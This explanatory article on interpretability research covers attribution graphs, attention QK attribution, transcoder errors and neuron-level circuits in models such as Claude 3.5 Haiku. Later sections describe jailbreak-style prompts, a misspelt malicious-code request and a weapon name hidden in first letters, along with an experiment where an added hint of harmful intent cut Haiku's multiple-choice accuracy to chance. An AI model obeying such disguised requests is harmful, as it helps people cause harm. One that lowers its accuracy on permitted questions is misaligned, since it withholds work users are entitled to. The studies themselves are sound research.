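Suppose the sample has four tokens and the target's activations on them are 0, 0, 1 and 3. Three sources have these values:

| Source | Activations | Virtual weight | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |

For B, the average of a_t × a_s is (2 + 6) / 4 = 2 and the average of a_t is 1, so the TWERA is (2 / 1) × 0.5 = 1. A has a larger weight than B, but its TWERA is 0 because A is never active at the same time as the target.

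TWERA also removes C, which may be a mistake. C's strong negative weight could be why the target is inactive on the first two tokens. If one feature always fully suppresses another, the two are never active together, so TWERA treats their connection as unused.

For the "say a game name" feature, ranking connections by TWERA brought many more interpretable ones to the top. It kept the links to another game-name feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, and filtered out many unrelated ones. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also scored high because the features often occur together. So although TWERA removes interference, its scores partly reflect how often two features coincide rather than how strongly they are connected.

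### Why the weights were readable for arithmetic

For addition, a simpler filter was enough. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems and looked at the unadjusted virtual weights between them. This left 2,931 features in the research model, and most of the connections made sense.

The addition features form a more general version of the graph for 36+59. Features for adding a particular operand feed lookup features, which feed features for the sum. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Many features also promote plausible answers directly, so "_6 + _9" promotes all outputs ending in 5. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

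The filter works partly because it discards features that never occur in addition problems, along with all their interference. The operand plots also help because they describe features exactly, so a reader can check whether a positive weight between two of them makes sense. Most of the steps take place at the "=" token, after attention heads have brought the operands there, so the virtual weights capture a large part of the calculation. They wouldn't if each step depended on attention.

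Few other topics have these advantages. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for harmful requests in general receive input from features for particular kinds of harm, but they could make little sense of most other general connections.

The arithmetic weights are good evidence that the replacement model uses lookup features across two-digit addition. The evidence about the original model is narrower because the published interventions cover only a few prompts. The research model's features are similar to Haiku's but less precise. It answers 98.6% of the problems correctly, compared with 100% for Haiku.

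### Labels that turned out to be wrong

Ameisen and colleagues first labelled the addition features in the usual way, from example texts, and made many mistakes. They mislabelled a "_6 + _9" feature as "sum = _5" because the numbers that came next in the examples ended in 5. With that label, their account would have left out the lookup step, and the feature would have seemed to detect a sum directly from the operands.

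They also confused low-precision features of different scales with one another. In other cases, they couldn't tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or those numbers were just common in the dataset. The operand plots settled such questions.

No comparable plot exists for features that represent unknown names or harmful requests. Ameisen and colleagues expect worse errors there, for instance among dozens of slightly different refusal features. They suspect that labels such as "harmful request" combine features that play different roles at different depths. A chain of similar labels in such a graph is therefore best read as a rough description, even if interventions on the whole group succeed.

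### Other accounts of addition

This account largely agrees with what Nikankin and colleagues had found in four open models, including GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They concluded that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the logits of some plausible answers. About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the performance, and 91% of these matched a rule the researchers had defined, such as "the result is between 150 and 180". Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by 29 points on average, from 95%, and had less effect on other problems.

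Their evidence covers many more problems than the Haiku interventions do. But they treated the rules as an unordered collection, whereas Ameisen and colleagues traced how early rules feed into later ones and called the result a "graph of heuristics".

In 2026, Arora and colleagues applied their automatic grouping of neurons to an addition prompt that the model answers with 42. Some of the clusters concern operands, sums and last digits, and their labels resemble those for Haiku. Doubling the activity of any one of 14 such clusters left 42 as the top answer, with a probability between 75.0% and 99.6%. This is a weak test, because the strengthened neurons may already support the right answer. It also doesn't show whether separate paths calculate the sum's last digit and its size.

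Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that the vector representing each number lies close to a generalised helix. One component grows with the number, and the others trace circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, replacing the vector for a wrong first number with the vector for the right one raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 8.34. Using the fitted helix instead, which has only nine components, raised it by up to 7.21.

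They propose that the models add by rotating these circles like the hands of a clock. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, much like the ones-digit path in Haiku, while the straight component and the longest circle represent size. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary but note that some important Haiku features, such as those for sums starting with 9, don't fit a description in terms of periods.

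The main gap in the clock account is the step that combines the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but they couldn't isolate this calculation. It requires multiplying something that depends on a by something that depends on b, which a single feature can't do if it only adds up separate contributions. In the Haiku graph, lookup features occupy this position between the operands and the sum. They may be how a model approximates the multiplication, though no one has yet tested both descriptions on the same model.

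## Repeated names and multiple choice: when attention decides the answer

In the addition graph, attention heads brought the two operands to the "=" token, and features there did most of the computation. On other prompts, the important step is choosing which token to attend to. A standard graph can't explain that choice because it holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this made their graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two in detail.

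### "Sally" leads to "Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. These edges are correct, but they don't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to "visiting" or "sad".

The usual mechanism for this kind of repetition, known from much smaller models, is an induction head. If the text contains A, then B, then A again, the head attends from the second A to B and copies B. It depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token. In this prompt, the earlier head copies "Aunt" one position forward, so the residual stream at "Sally" also contains the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head matches the current token against that information,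 attends to "Sally" and raises its logit. Two attention layers without MLPs are enough for this, and older methods could explain it in such models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a step backwards.

Larger models can repeat text in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings, which models also use to translate words. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A standard attribution-graph edge adds up the contributions of all heads, so it can't show which kind of head copied a word.

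### "B" leads to "B"

The second prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the "B" token in the list and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)". It does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

Ameisen and colleagues searched further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Activating these features on option C made Haiku answer "C". Freezing the attention patterns kept the answer fixed, so the choice must depend on attention.

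The rest of their account was conjecture. They proposed that a "need answer" feature at the end of the prompt matches the "correct answer" features at 1945, so a head attends there and retrieves the letter. But they hadn't shown that "need answer" features exist, that the "correct answer" features influence where any head attends, or that one particular head is responsible. The model might instead attach a shared marker to "B" and "1945" and use it to attend directly to the letter.

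Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence that attention matters here. In other models, they traced the choice of answer letter to attention in a few middle layers.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

The remedy that Kamath and colleagues propose starts with the attention score, the raw number that a head calculates before the softmax function turns all the scores into weights. The head multiplies the stream at the query position, from which it attends, by a matrix W_Q. It multiplies the stream at the key position, which it may attend to, by a matrix W_K. The score is the dot product of the results:

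score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues train SAEs on the residual stream, which let them write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias b and an error e:

x_q = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + e_q

and likewise for x_k. Multiplying out the brackets gives

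score = sum over query features i and key features j of aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + terms with a bias or an error

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. Ge and colleagues had split scores the same way in 2024 but explored the results less deeply. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, the feature vectors have to go through the frozen normalisation first. Many current models also rotate the query and key vectors according to position, so the matrix between them depends on the distance between the tokens, and the formula must be adjusted to match.

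Haiku completes a longer version of the first prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", with "Sue". The table uses invented numbers for a head that attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue". The third number in each product is the fixed weight vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ.

| Query feature at the second "Mary" | Key feature "token after Mary", activation 1.5 | Key feature "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 |
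|---|---|---|
| "Mary", activation 2 | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

Leaving out biases and errors, the score is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.6 = 4.7. Most of it comes from two matching pairs. Kamath and colleagues saw this pattern in Haiku, where "Mary" matched "token after Mary", the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, and the mixed pairs contributed little. The heads therefore matched on two separate things at once. The real scores also included other terms, such as a query-side bias that raised the scores for names in general.

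The contribution of each pair depends on both features. Removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the key side eliminates its column and lowers the score by 2.0. Doubling the activation of "Mary" doubles the first row and raises the score by 3.4. A standard edge has one source and one target, so it can't represent an effect that depends on two sources.

### Dividing an edge among heads

Large models have many heads, and most have little to do with a given answer. To find which ones to examine, Kamath and colleagues divide each edge into the parts that each head carried.

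This is difficult in a standard graph because so many chains of heads can connect two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the transcoder features with SAE features at every layer of the residual stream. They draw edges only between adjacent layers, so no path between two features can run through more than one head. Each edge is the sum of what travels through attention, through the MLP and straight along the residual stream. The attention part is

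sum over heads h of a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

Here s and t are the source and target features, p_s and p_t are their positions, O_h V_h is the head's OV matrix, and the last factor is its attention weight. Each head's term is called its head loading. Unlike the edge formula for transcoders, this one includes the target's activation and uses the target's decoder vector, because Kamath and colleagues use the SAE encoder only to find activations.

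Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2 and the "say Sally" feature it feeds has an activation of 1. For the first head, v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s is 0.5 and the attention weight is 0.9, so its loading is 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. For the second head, the values are 0.8 and 0.1, so its loading is 0.16. The second head would transmit more than the first if both attended equally to "Sally", but on this prompt the first carries 85% of the total. A reader would therefore start with the first head's QK attributions.

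Because the new edges are computed without transcoders, the part of an edge that runs through the MLP may hold only for small changes on one prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried two methods that keep transcoders for the MLPs, but errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

### What the pairs showed

For "Aunt Sally", a small set of heads carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt. Their QK attributions combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. In the earlier step, mostly one group of heads attended from "Sally" to "Aunt", because features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Haiku thus works broadly like the textbook mechanism but matches more general properties than the exact token. The analysis left out position, so it doesn't explain how Haiku would choose between two aunts mentioned earlier.

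To test the account, Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally" only where the selected heads read their keys. This is more precise than ordinary steering because it leaves the features' other effects unchanged. With negative steering, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, possibly because later heads took over when the first ones stopped attending. Freezing attention in the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which supports that explanation.

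The multiple-choice results confirmed much of the earlier conjecture. "Correct answer" features acted on the key side. The heads generally tended to attend to them, and did so more strongly when query features indicated that a multiple-choice answer was due. Kamath and colleagues then suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C, again on the key side. They took the changes in Haiku's answer as support for the mechanism.

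The method still didn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question, but error nodes obscured most of the inputs from other tokens.

In the two remaining cases, the meaning depends on the choice of head. In the prompt that asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". When Kamath and colleagues suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku began to predict "petit" and synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect.

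In the other case, Haiku is asked either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red, and has to answer yes or no. Tracing back from either answer led to similar features at the word "banana", so explaining the difference required looking at the attention heads. Yellow together with banana raised the scores of "concordance heads", which led to "Yes", and lowered those of "discordance heads", which led to "No". Red had the opposite effects. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature on the query side moved attention from the concordance heads to the discordance heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

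The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Their query features represented numbers spaced 5 apart, and Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that Haiku calculated the sum and then compared it with 23. Haiku may therefore check a sum with a different mechanism from the lookup features it uses to produce one.

### Do "correct answer" features explain multiple choice in general?

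One question about a war is a narrow basis for a general mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work in which researchers later applied the method to 129 questions with two options each. Pairs of "correct answer" and "need answer" features again raised attention to the right option, far more than 1,000 randomly chosen pairs did. The researchers were mainly studying a failure in which Haiku answered every question correctly when the question appeared alone, but only 48.1%, about the rate expected from guessing, when an added sentence suggested that the user meant harm.

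The "correct answer" features usually still favoured the right option, but a feature associated with refusal lowered attention to that option. Suppressing the refusal feature on the query side of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%. This experiment is a stronger test than the war question because it covers a whole dataset and corrects an error that occurred without steering.

The LessWrong forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* describes evidence against a general mechanism of this kind. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so if the options come before the question, it can't determine which option is correct while processing them. In three combinations of Llama 3 model and question type, accuracy was at least 90% whether the options came before or after the question. Nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer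 in both orders, and the leading heads had the same ranking.

The argument from word order is sound, and it rules out "correct answer" features as the only mechanism. The comparison of heads is weaker evidence because one head can respond to different pairs of features in different contexts. The comparison also covers only the heads' direct effects on the output, and it uses a different family of models from Haiku.

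*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which Haiku's "answer selection" head was most active. In sentiment classification and dialogue, the head matched other query features with other features that mark relevant content, then copied that content to the output. This could reconcile the results, because such a head could handle both question orders, with "correct answer" features as just one of its possible keys. No one has tested this in the Llama models.

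### Long lists of pairs and competing positions

The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for every two positions it compares. A 20-token prompt has 210 such comparisons, counting each token with itself, so the full breakdown for one head has 2.1 million terms. Head loadings limit the search to the heads and positions that matter for an edge, and readers can then rank the remaining pairs by size.

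A feature pair that contributes a lot to a position's score doesn't necessarily explain why the head attends there, because the softmax weights each position by its score relative to the others. Suppose that "Sue", with its score of 4.7, competes only with the first "Mary", whose score is 2.7. The softmax gives "Sue" a weight of 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If the pair of aunt-or-uncle features contributes 1.6 to both scores, it accounts for a third of the score for "Sue" but has no effect on this weight. Kamath and colleagues can calculate attributions for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative effects. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and otherwise to another. An analysis of one query and one key at a time would miss this.

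Both the query and the key contain errors. If features supply 80% of what a head reads at each position, pairs of features account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The other 36% involves at least one error. In the experiment on harmful intent, Anthropic's researchers found error terms that interacted with the refusal feature in ways they couldn't fully describe.

A behaviour may also be spread over several heads, none of which is interpretable alone. This is called attention superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that it happens but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They found the reverse, a single head with several unrelated functions. It attended between successive line breaks, between parts of long words and between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The head attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The QK attributions for individual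 years looked sensible but didn't reveal this range. Like an ordinary graph, a list of pairs from one prompt can be accurate and still miss the general rule.

Luger and colleagues tested another head without steering, by editing the text. This head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently irrelevant "a", with a weight of 0.87. The feature pair that contributed most was a query feature for Ivory Coast and a key feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had brought to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. They had already found that the head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as expected from that pattern. With the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. That is well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention.

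*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. It then attributes the attention score to those parts instead of listing individual pairs. This should give shorter explanations, but the contrastive method depends on researchers choosing suitable comparisons.

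### Replacing attention layers

QK attribution explains the original heads. A more ambitious approach is to replace whole attention layers with sparse units, as transcoders do for MLPs.

The multi-token transcoders described on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread partly do this. Each feature detects something at one position and moves it to others, using its own weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A single feature can therefore capture a behaviour that the model spreads over several heads. But the patterns still come from the original model, so the features don't explain how the model computes them. Kamath and colleagues also found that multi-token transcoders, among other methods, produced too many errors.

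Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, also learns new QK parts. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) combines it with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. The resulting graph recovered the induction mechanism, including what determined where the model attended. The paper reports finding no behaviour more interesting than this and attributes that to the small model's limited abilities. The experiment shows that a graph can include attention throughout, but not that the approach works on prompts like the multiple-choice question.

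Luger and colleagues are sceptical of how these methods represent what a head moves. Each learned unit writes in a single direction, but an induction head can copy thousands of different tokens, so the methods have to split one copying behaviour across many units. Lorsa's QK parts can also be as complicated as those of an ordinary head, so much of the original interpretation problem remains.

Researchers can also retrain the model to make its own attention simpler. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 further to use sparse attention, then fitted cross-layer transcoders to the original and sparse versions. The sparse version needed on average 16.1 times fewer query–key position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one case, five heads did what took more than forty in the original. But the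 graphs describe the retrained model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original, so the approach is most useful to developers who are willing to deploy the sparse version.

None of these alternatives has become standard. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a paper on training better transcoders, still defines circuit tracing as replacing only the MLPs.

### What the public tools include

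In their joint 2025 post, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that no one had yet reproduced the attention method on open models. That has since partly changed. Neuronpedia's attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B let users examine why the model attended to "Sally" as well as what it copied from there.

HeadVis followed in May 2026. It displays a head's attention on many texts and can break down both its QK and OV parts into pairs of features. Anthropic hosts demonstrations for all the heads of Gemma 3 1B and some of Haiku's. The public code contains only the display and specifications for the two programs that supply its data, so users who want attributions for another model have to write those programs and provide the features themselves. The release also omits two functions that Luger and colleagues relied on. One tests a head on a new sentence, and the other finds which heads attend most strongly between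 two chosen tokens.

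## A disguised request and an unknown name: what the graph leaves out

A graph can also fail even when attention patterns matter little. The transcoders may have no features for what the model is computing, or the feature that explains the answer may be inactive and therefore absent from the graph. Both problems occur in graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A refusal that cannot be traced

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request in garbled spelling for malicious code, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt. Tracing their inputs back through the graph does not reveal which words gave the request away, because almost all the nodes on the garbled tokens were error nodes.

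An error node stands for whatever the transcoder missed, but its outgoing edges are as exact as a feature's. They show which later nodes the missing part raised or lowered and by how much, but not what it represents or where it came from. Haiku may have refused because it decoded the intended words, because it recognised one fragment, or because the spelling itself was strange. The graph is consistent with all three. Garbling a harmless request in the same way would help separate them, since only the last predicts another refusal.

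Error nodes can also make a graph's features look less important than they are. If the original MLP in the worked network writes the layer-2 error only when feature F is active, that error is part of F's effect, but the graph shows it as an independent source.

### How much the transcoders miss

Ameisen and colleagues report these averages for their largest cross-layer transcoders:

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
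|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

If these errors are relative to the squared length of the MLP output, the typical error vector is √0.115 = 0.34 times as long as the output in the research model and √0.217 = 0.47 times as long in Haiku. So the transcoders miss a substantial part of the output even on ordinary text. Larger transcoders had lower error in both models, with about the same number of active features in the research model and fewer in Haiku.

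Errors of this size help explain why the research model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts when transcoders replaced its MLPs without error vectors. The test excluded the easiest tokens, so the match would probably be higher on unselected text. In a finished graph, the error vectors correct the output, so a reader has to use the replacement score to see the gap.

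### Why unusual prompts produce more error

Training minimises a transcoder's average loss over a large sample of text, so when the number of features is limited, it favours features for what occurs often. Ameisen and colleagues say that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model may know. They are not surprised that the graph for the garbled request has many error nodes, because the request is so unlike typical text.

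Research on SAEs supports this explanation. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the errors of a fully trained SAE should meet. The errors should contain no pattern that a small change to a feature could capture, because training should already have made that change. SAEs trained on web text broke these conditions when run on computer code. The clearest violations came from features that respond to formatting or byte-level information in web text but to whitespace in code. The dictionaries evidently lacked structure useful for code.

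*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) takes the opposite approach and trains SAEs for Gemma-2 9B only on clinical text. On such text, these SAEs left smaller errors than general-purpose ones. Training a transcoder on misspelt requests might likewise reveal more of the path to Haiku's refusal, but neither paper tested transcoders.

### Do the errors have structure?

If errors were random noise, a reader could ignore them. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they are far from random. They ran SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 token positions and looked for the matrix B that best predicts the SAE's error from the model's activation vector x:

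error = Bx + remainder

The first term is the linear error and the remainder is the nonlinear error. On held-out positions, the linear term explained 15% to 72% of the error vector's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger and smaller SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens.

Engels and colleagues think the linear part of the error contains many features that the SAE hasn't learned yet, so a larger dictionary should recover some of it. But the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in Gemma's middle layers as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed it less well than those trained on the linear part, and their features were less interpretable. Both parts worsened the model's predictions in proportion to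 their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

Better methods of choosing the feature activations barely reduced the nonlinear error. Predicting it from the SAE outputs of earlier layers helped more, which suggests that dictionaries at other layers represent some of the information that one layer's dictionary misses.

Its origin is still uncertain. The overview *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes structure that doesn't suit a sparse dictionary from faults in training, such as features that never become active. Some activations may be dense, with many components active at once, but the overview treats this as a proposed explanation because no one has identified those components in a trained model.

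An SAE's error always depends on the activation vector, but it is surprising that so much of that dependence is linear. If transcoder errors behave the same way, researchers could in principle give the linear part of an error node incoming edges. They could then trace a path for the garbled request through the error node, although the node would still have no label and so would not be readable.

### Why Haiku doesn't apologise for Michael Jordan

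The earlier graph for Michael Jordan showed what raised the logit of "basketball". When a user asks Haiku the same question, we also need to explain why it answers at all. If the user asks which sport "Michael Batkin" (an invented name) plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. If the prompt is plain text, not formatted as a conversation, Haiku guesses "Pickleball".

In the graph for the apology, Lindsey and colleagues found sports features that promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features receive positive input from features that are active in almost any user-assistant conversation, so they appear to be on by default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which receive input from the tokens of the name and from a general feature for first names.

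When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features are now inactive or only weakly active, because features for known people and known answers suppress them. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what this does to the graph:

| Input to a "can't answer" feature | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation features | 3 | 3 |
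| Unknown-name features | 2 | 0 |
| Known-person and known-answer features | 0 | −4 |
| Preactivation | 5 | −1 |
| Activation, with a threshold of 1 | 5 | 0 |

An edge is the source's activation times a weight, and the "can't answer" feature is inactive on the Jordan prompt, so every edge from it is zero. The logit of "Basketball" is still the exact sum of its incoming edges, so the arithmetic doesn't reveal that a node is missing. But without the −4 input, the feature's preactivation would be 3, the feature would be active, and Haiku's output might have been an apology.

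### Recovering the missing node with a second prompt

Ameisen and colleagues recovered such features by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. They found the "can't answer" features on the Batkin prompt and could then trace those features' inputs on the Jordan prompt, because even an inactive feature has a preactivation. The negative edges came from known-person and known-answer features, which Michael Jordan features had activated.

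Interventions support this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other results fit less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' original activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

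The same features helped explain an error Haiku made without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's co-authors, it said it couldn't name one with confidence. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt made Haiku decline to answer, and activating them on the Batson prompt made it invent an answer. Haiku thus seems to have responded to a familiar name as it would to a question it could answer. The researchers could look for this only because the Jordan comparison had already identified these features.

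A contrast can also help explain why a model didn't refuse. Lindsey and colleagues studied a prompt that hid a weapon's name in the first letters of other words and requested instructions for making the weapon. Haiku assembled the word and began a harmful answer, then refused after one sentence. The graphs for the first few words of the answer showed mainly copying and grammar and didn't show why Haiku hadn't refused sooner.

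The researchers used a plain version of the request to find features to check in the disguised one. Two features that seemed related to refusal were active on the assembled word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their highest activation on the plain request. Features for a request to make the weapon were not active on that word at all. When the researchers activated one of these, features for harmful requests also became active, and Haiku could refuse immediately. This worked only when they let attention patterns change, so a standard graph again leaves out part of the explanation.

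### Why an automatic search is difficult

To choose a contrasting prompt, a researcher already needs some idea of what might have happened differently. That weakens one of the main advantages of attribution graphs, that a reader can explore them without a hypothesis.

An automatic search would have to consider nearly all of the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder, because only about one in 128,000 is active on a typical token. Most of the inactive ones are irrelevant, for instance because they respond to a different language or topic. The search would have to find the few that would have been active if something else had not suppressed them.

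Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features and collecting the inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from being active, but they report no results. This method could also miss features with several suppressors. In the example, suppose the −4 consists of −2 from known-person features and −2 from known-answer features. Ablating either group alone raises the preactivation from −1 to 1, which doesn't exceed the threshold, so the "can't answer" feature stays inactive. Testing pairs of ablations would find the feature, but the number of runs would grow roughly with the square of the number of candidates.

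Looking at weights across many texts doesn't solve the problem either, because filters such as TWERA discard the connection between two features when one always suppresses the other.

### Building graphs from neurons

A more radical solution to the error problem is to use the model's own neurons as nodes, which eliminates the learned dictionary and its reconstruction error. But a neuron's output isn't a linear function of the residual stream, even with attention patterns and normalisation denominators frozen.

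In Llama 3.1 and many other current models, each MLP neuron calculates two numbers from the stream, a gate g and a second value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g × σ(g)

Here σ(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with g. To divide the activation h among earlier nodes, researchers need a rule for the SiLU and another for the product. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining the outputs of neural networks:

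| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attention | Hold the attention pattern constant |
| Normalisation | Hold the denominator constant |
| SiLU | Hold σ(g) constant and treat g as the only variable |
| Product of two inputs | Give each input half the credit |

The first two rules are the same as for transcoder graphs. The other two replace the ordinary derivatives on the backward pass and leave the model's forward pass unchanged.

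Suppose g = 2 and u = 3. Then σ(g) is 0.88, SiLU(g) is 1.76 and h is 5.28. The credit for each input is

gate: 2 × 0.88 × 3 / 2 = 2.64

second value: 3 × 1.76 / 2 = 2.64

The two amounts add up to h. If an earlier neuron provides 1.5 of the gate's 2, it gets three quarters of the gate's credit, or 1.98. Ordinary derivatives would give the gate 6.54 and the second value 5.28, for a total of 11.82, which is more than twice h.

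The equal split is a convention. Setting either input to zero would remove the whole 5.28, so the model provides no basis for saying that each contributed half. Unlike a transcoder graph, which marks what it can't explain with error nodes, a neuron graph has no such marks, and a reader can't see the assumptions built into its edge weights.

There is good evidence that the rules work better than ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested them on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. They measured each component's true effect by activation patching, which replaces its activation with the one from the paired prompt and reruns the model. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates correlated at 0.956 with these effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. However, GPT-2 has no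 gates, so this figure doesn't test the equal split. RelP also did better than ordinary gradients on the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, which have gates.

### How sparse neuron circuits are

A graph of neurons is useful only if a fairly small number of neurons accounts for the model's answer. Researchers at Transluce and Stanford tested this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the subject–verb agreement task that Marks and colleagues had used. For each type of sentence, they selected neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of prompts and evaluated them on 40 others.

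They measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting everything outside it to its average activation:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty)

Here m is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. The subscripts refer to the circuit alone, the model with every candidate node averaged out, and the intact model. If the three values are 3.6, 0 and 4, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged out the circuit and kept everything else, which should destroy the model's performance if the circuit includes all the important neurons.

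About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, similar to SAE features. Much of the improvement over earlier work came from measuring neurons at a different point in the MLP. According to the researchers, previous comparisons had used the MLP's output coordinates, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that matrix made the circuits about 100 times smaller. This probably helps explain why Marks and colleagues needed some 1,500 "neurons" for half of the performance. RelP closed the remaining gap with SAEs and needed only one backward pass, while the previous method, integrated gradients, used ten.

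The edges were much less sparse. Starting from 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. That is too many for a person to read, so a small set of neurons doesn't guarantee a simple explanation. Edges that represented only direct effects worked better than edges that included paths through other neurons, which supports the same choice in transcoder graphs.

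### Can people read the neurons?

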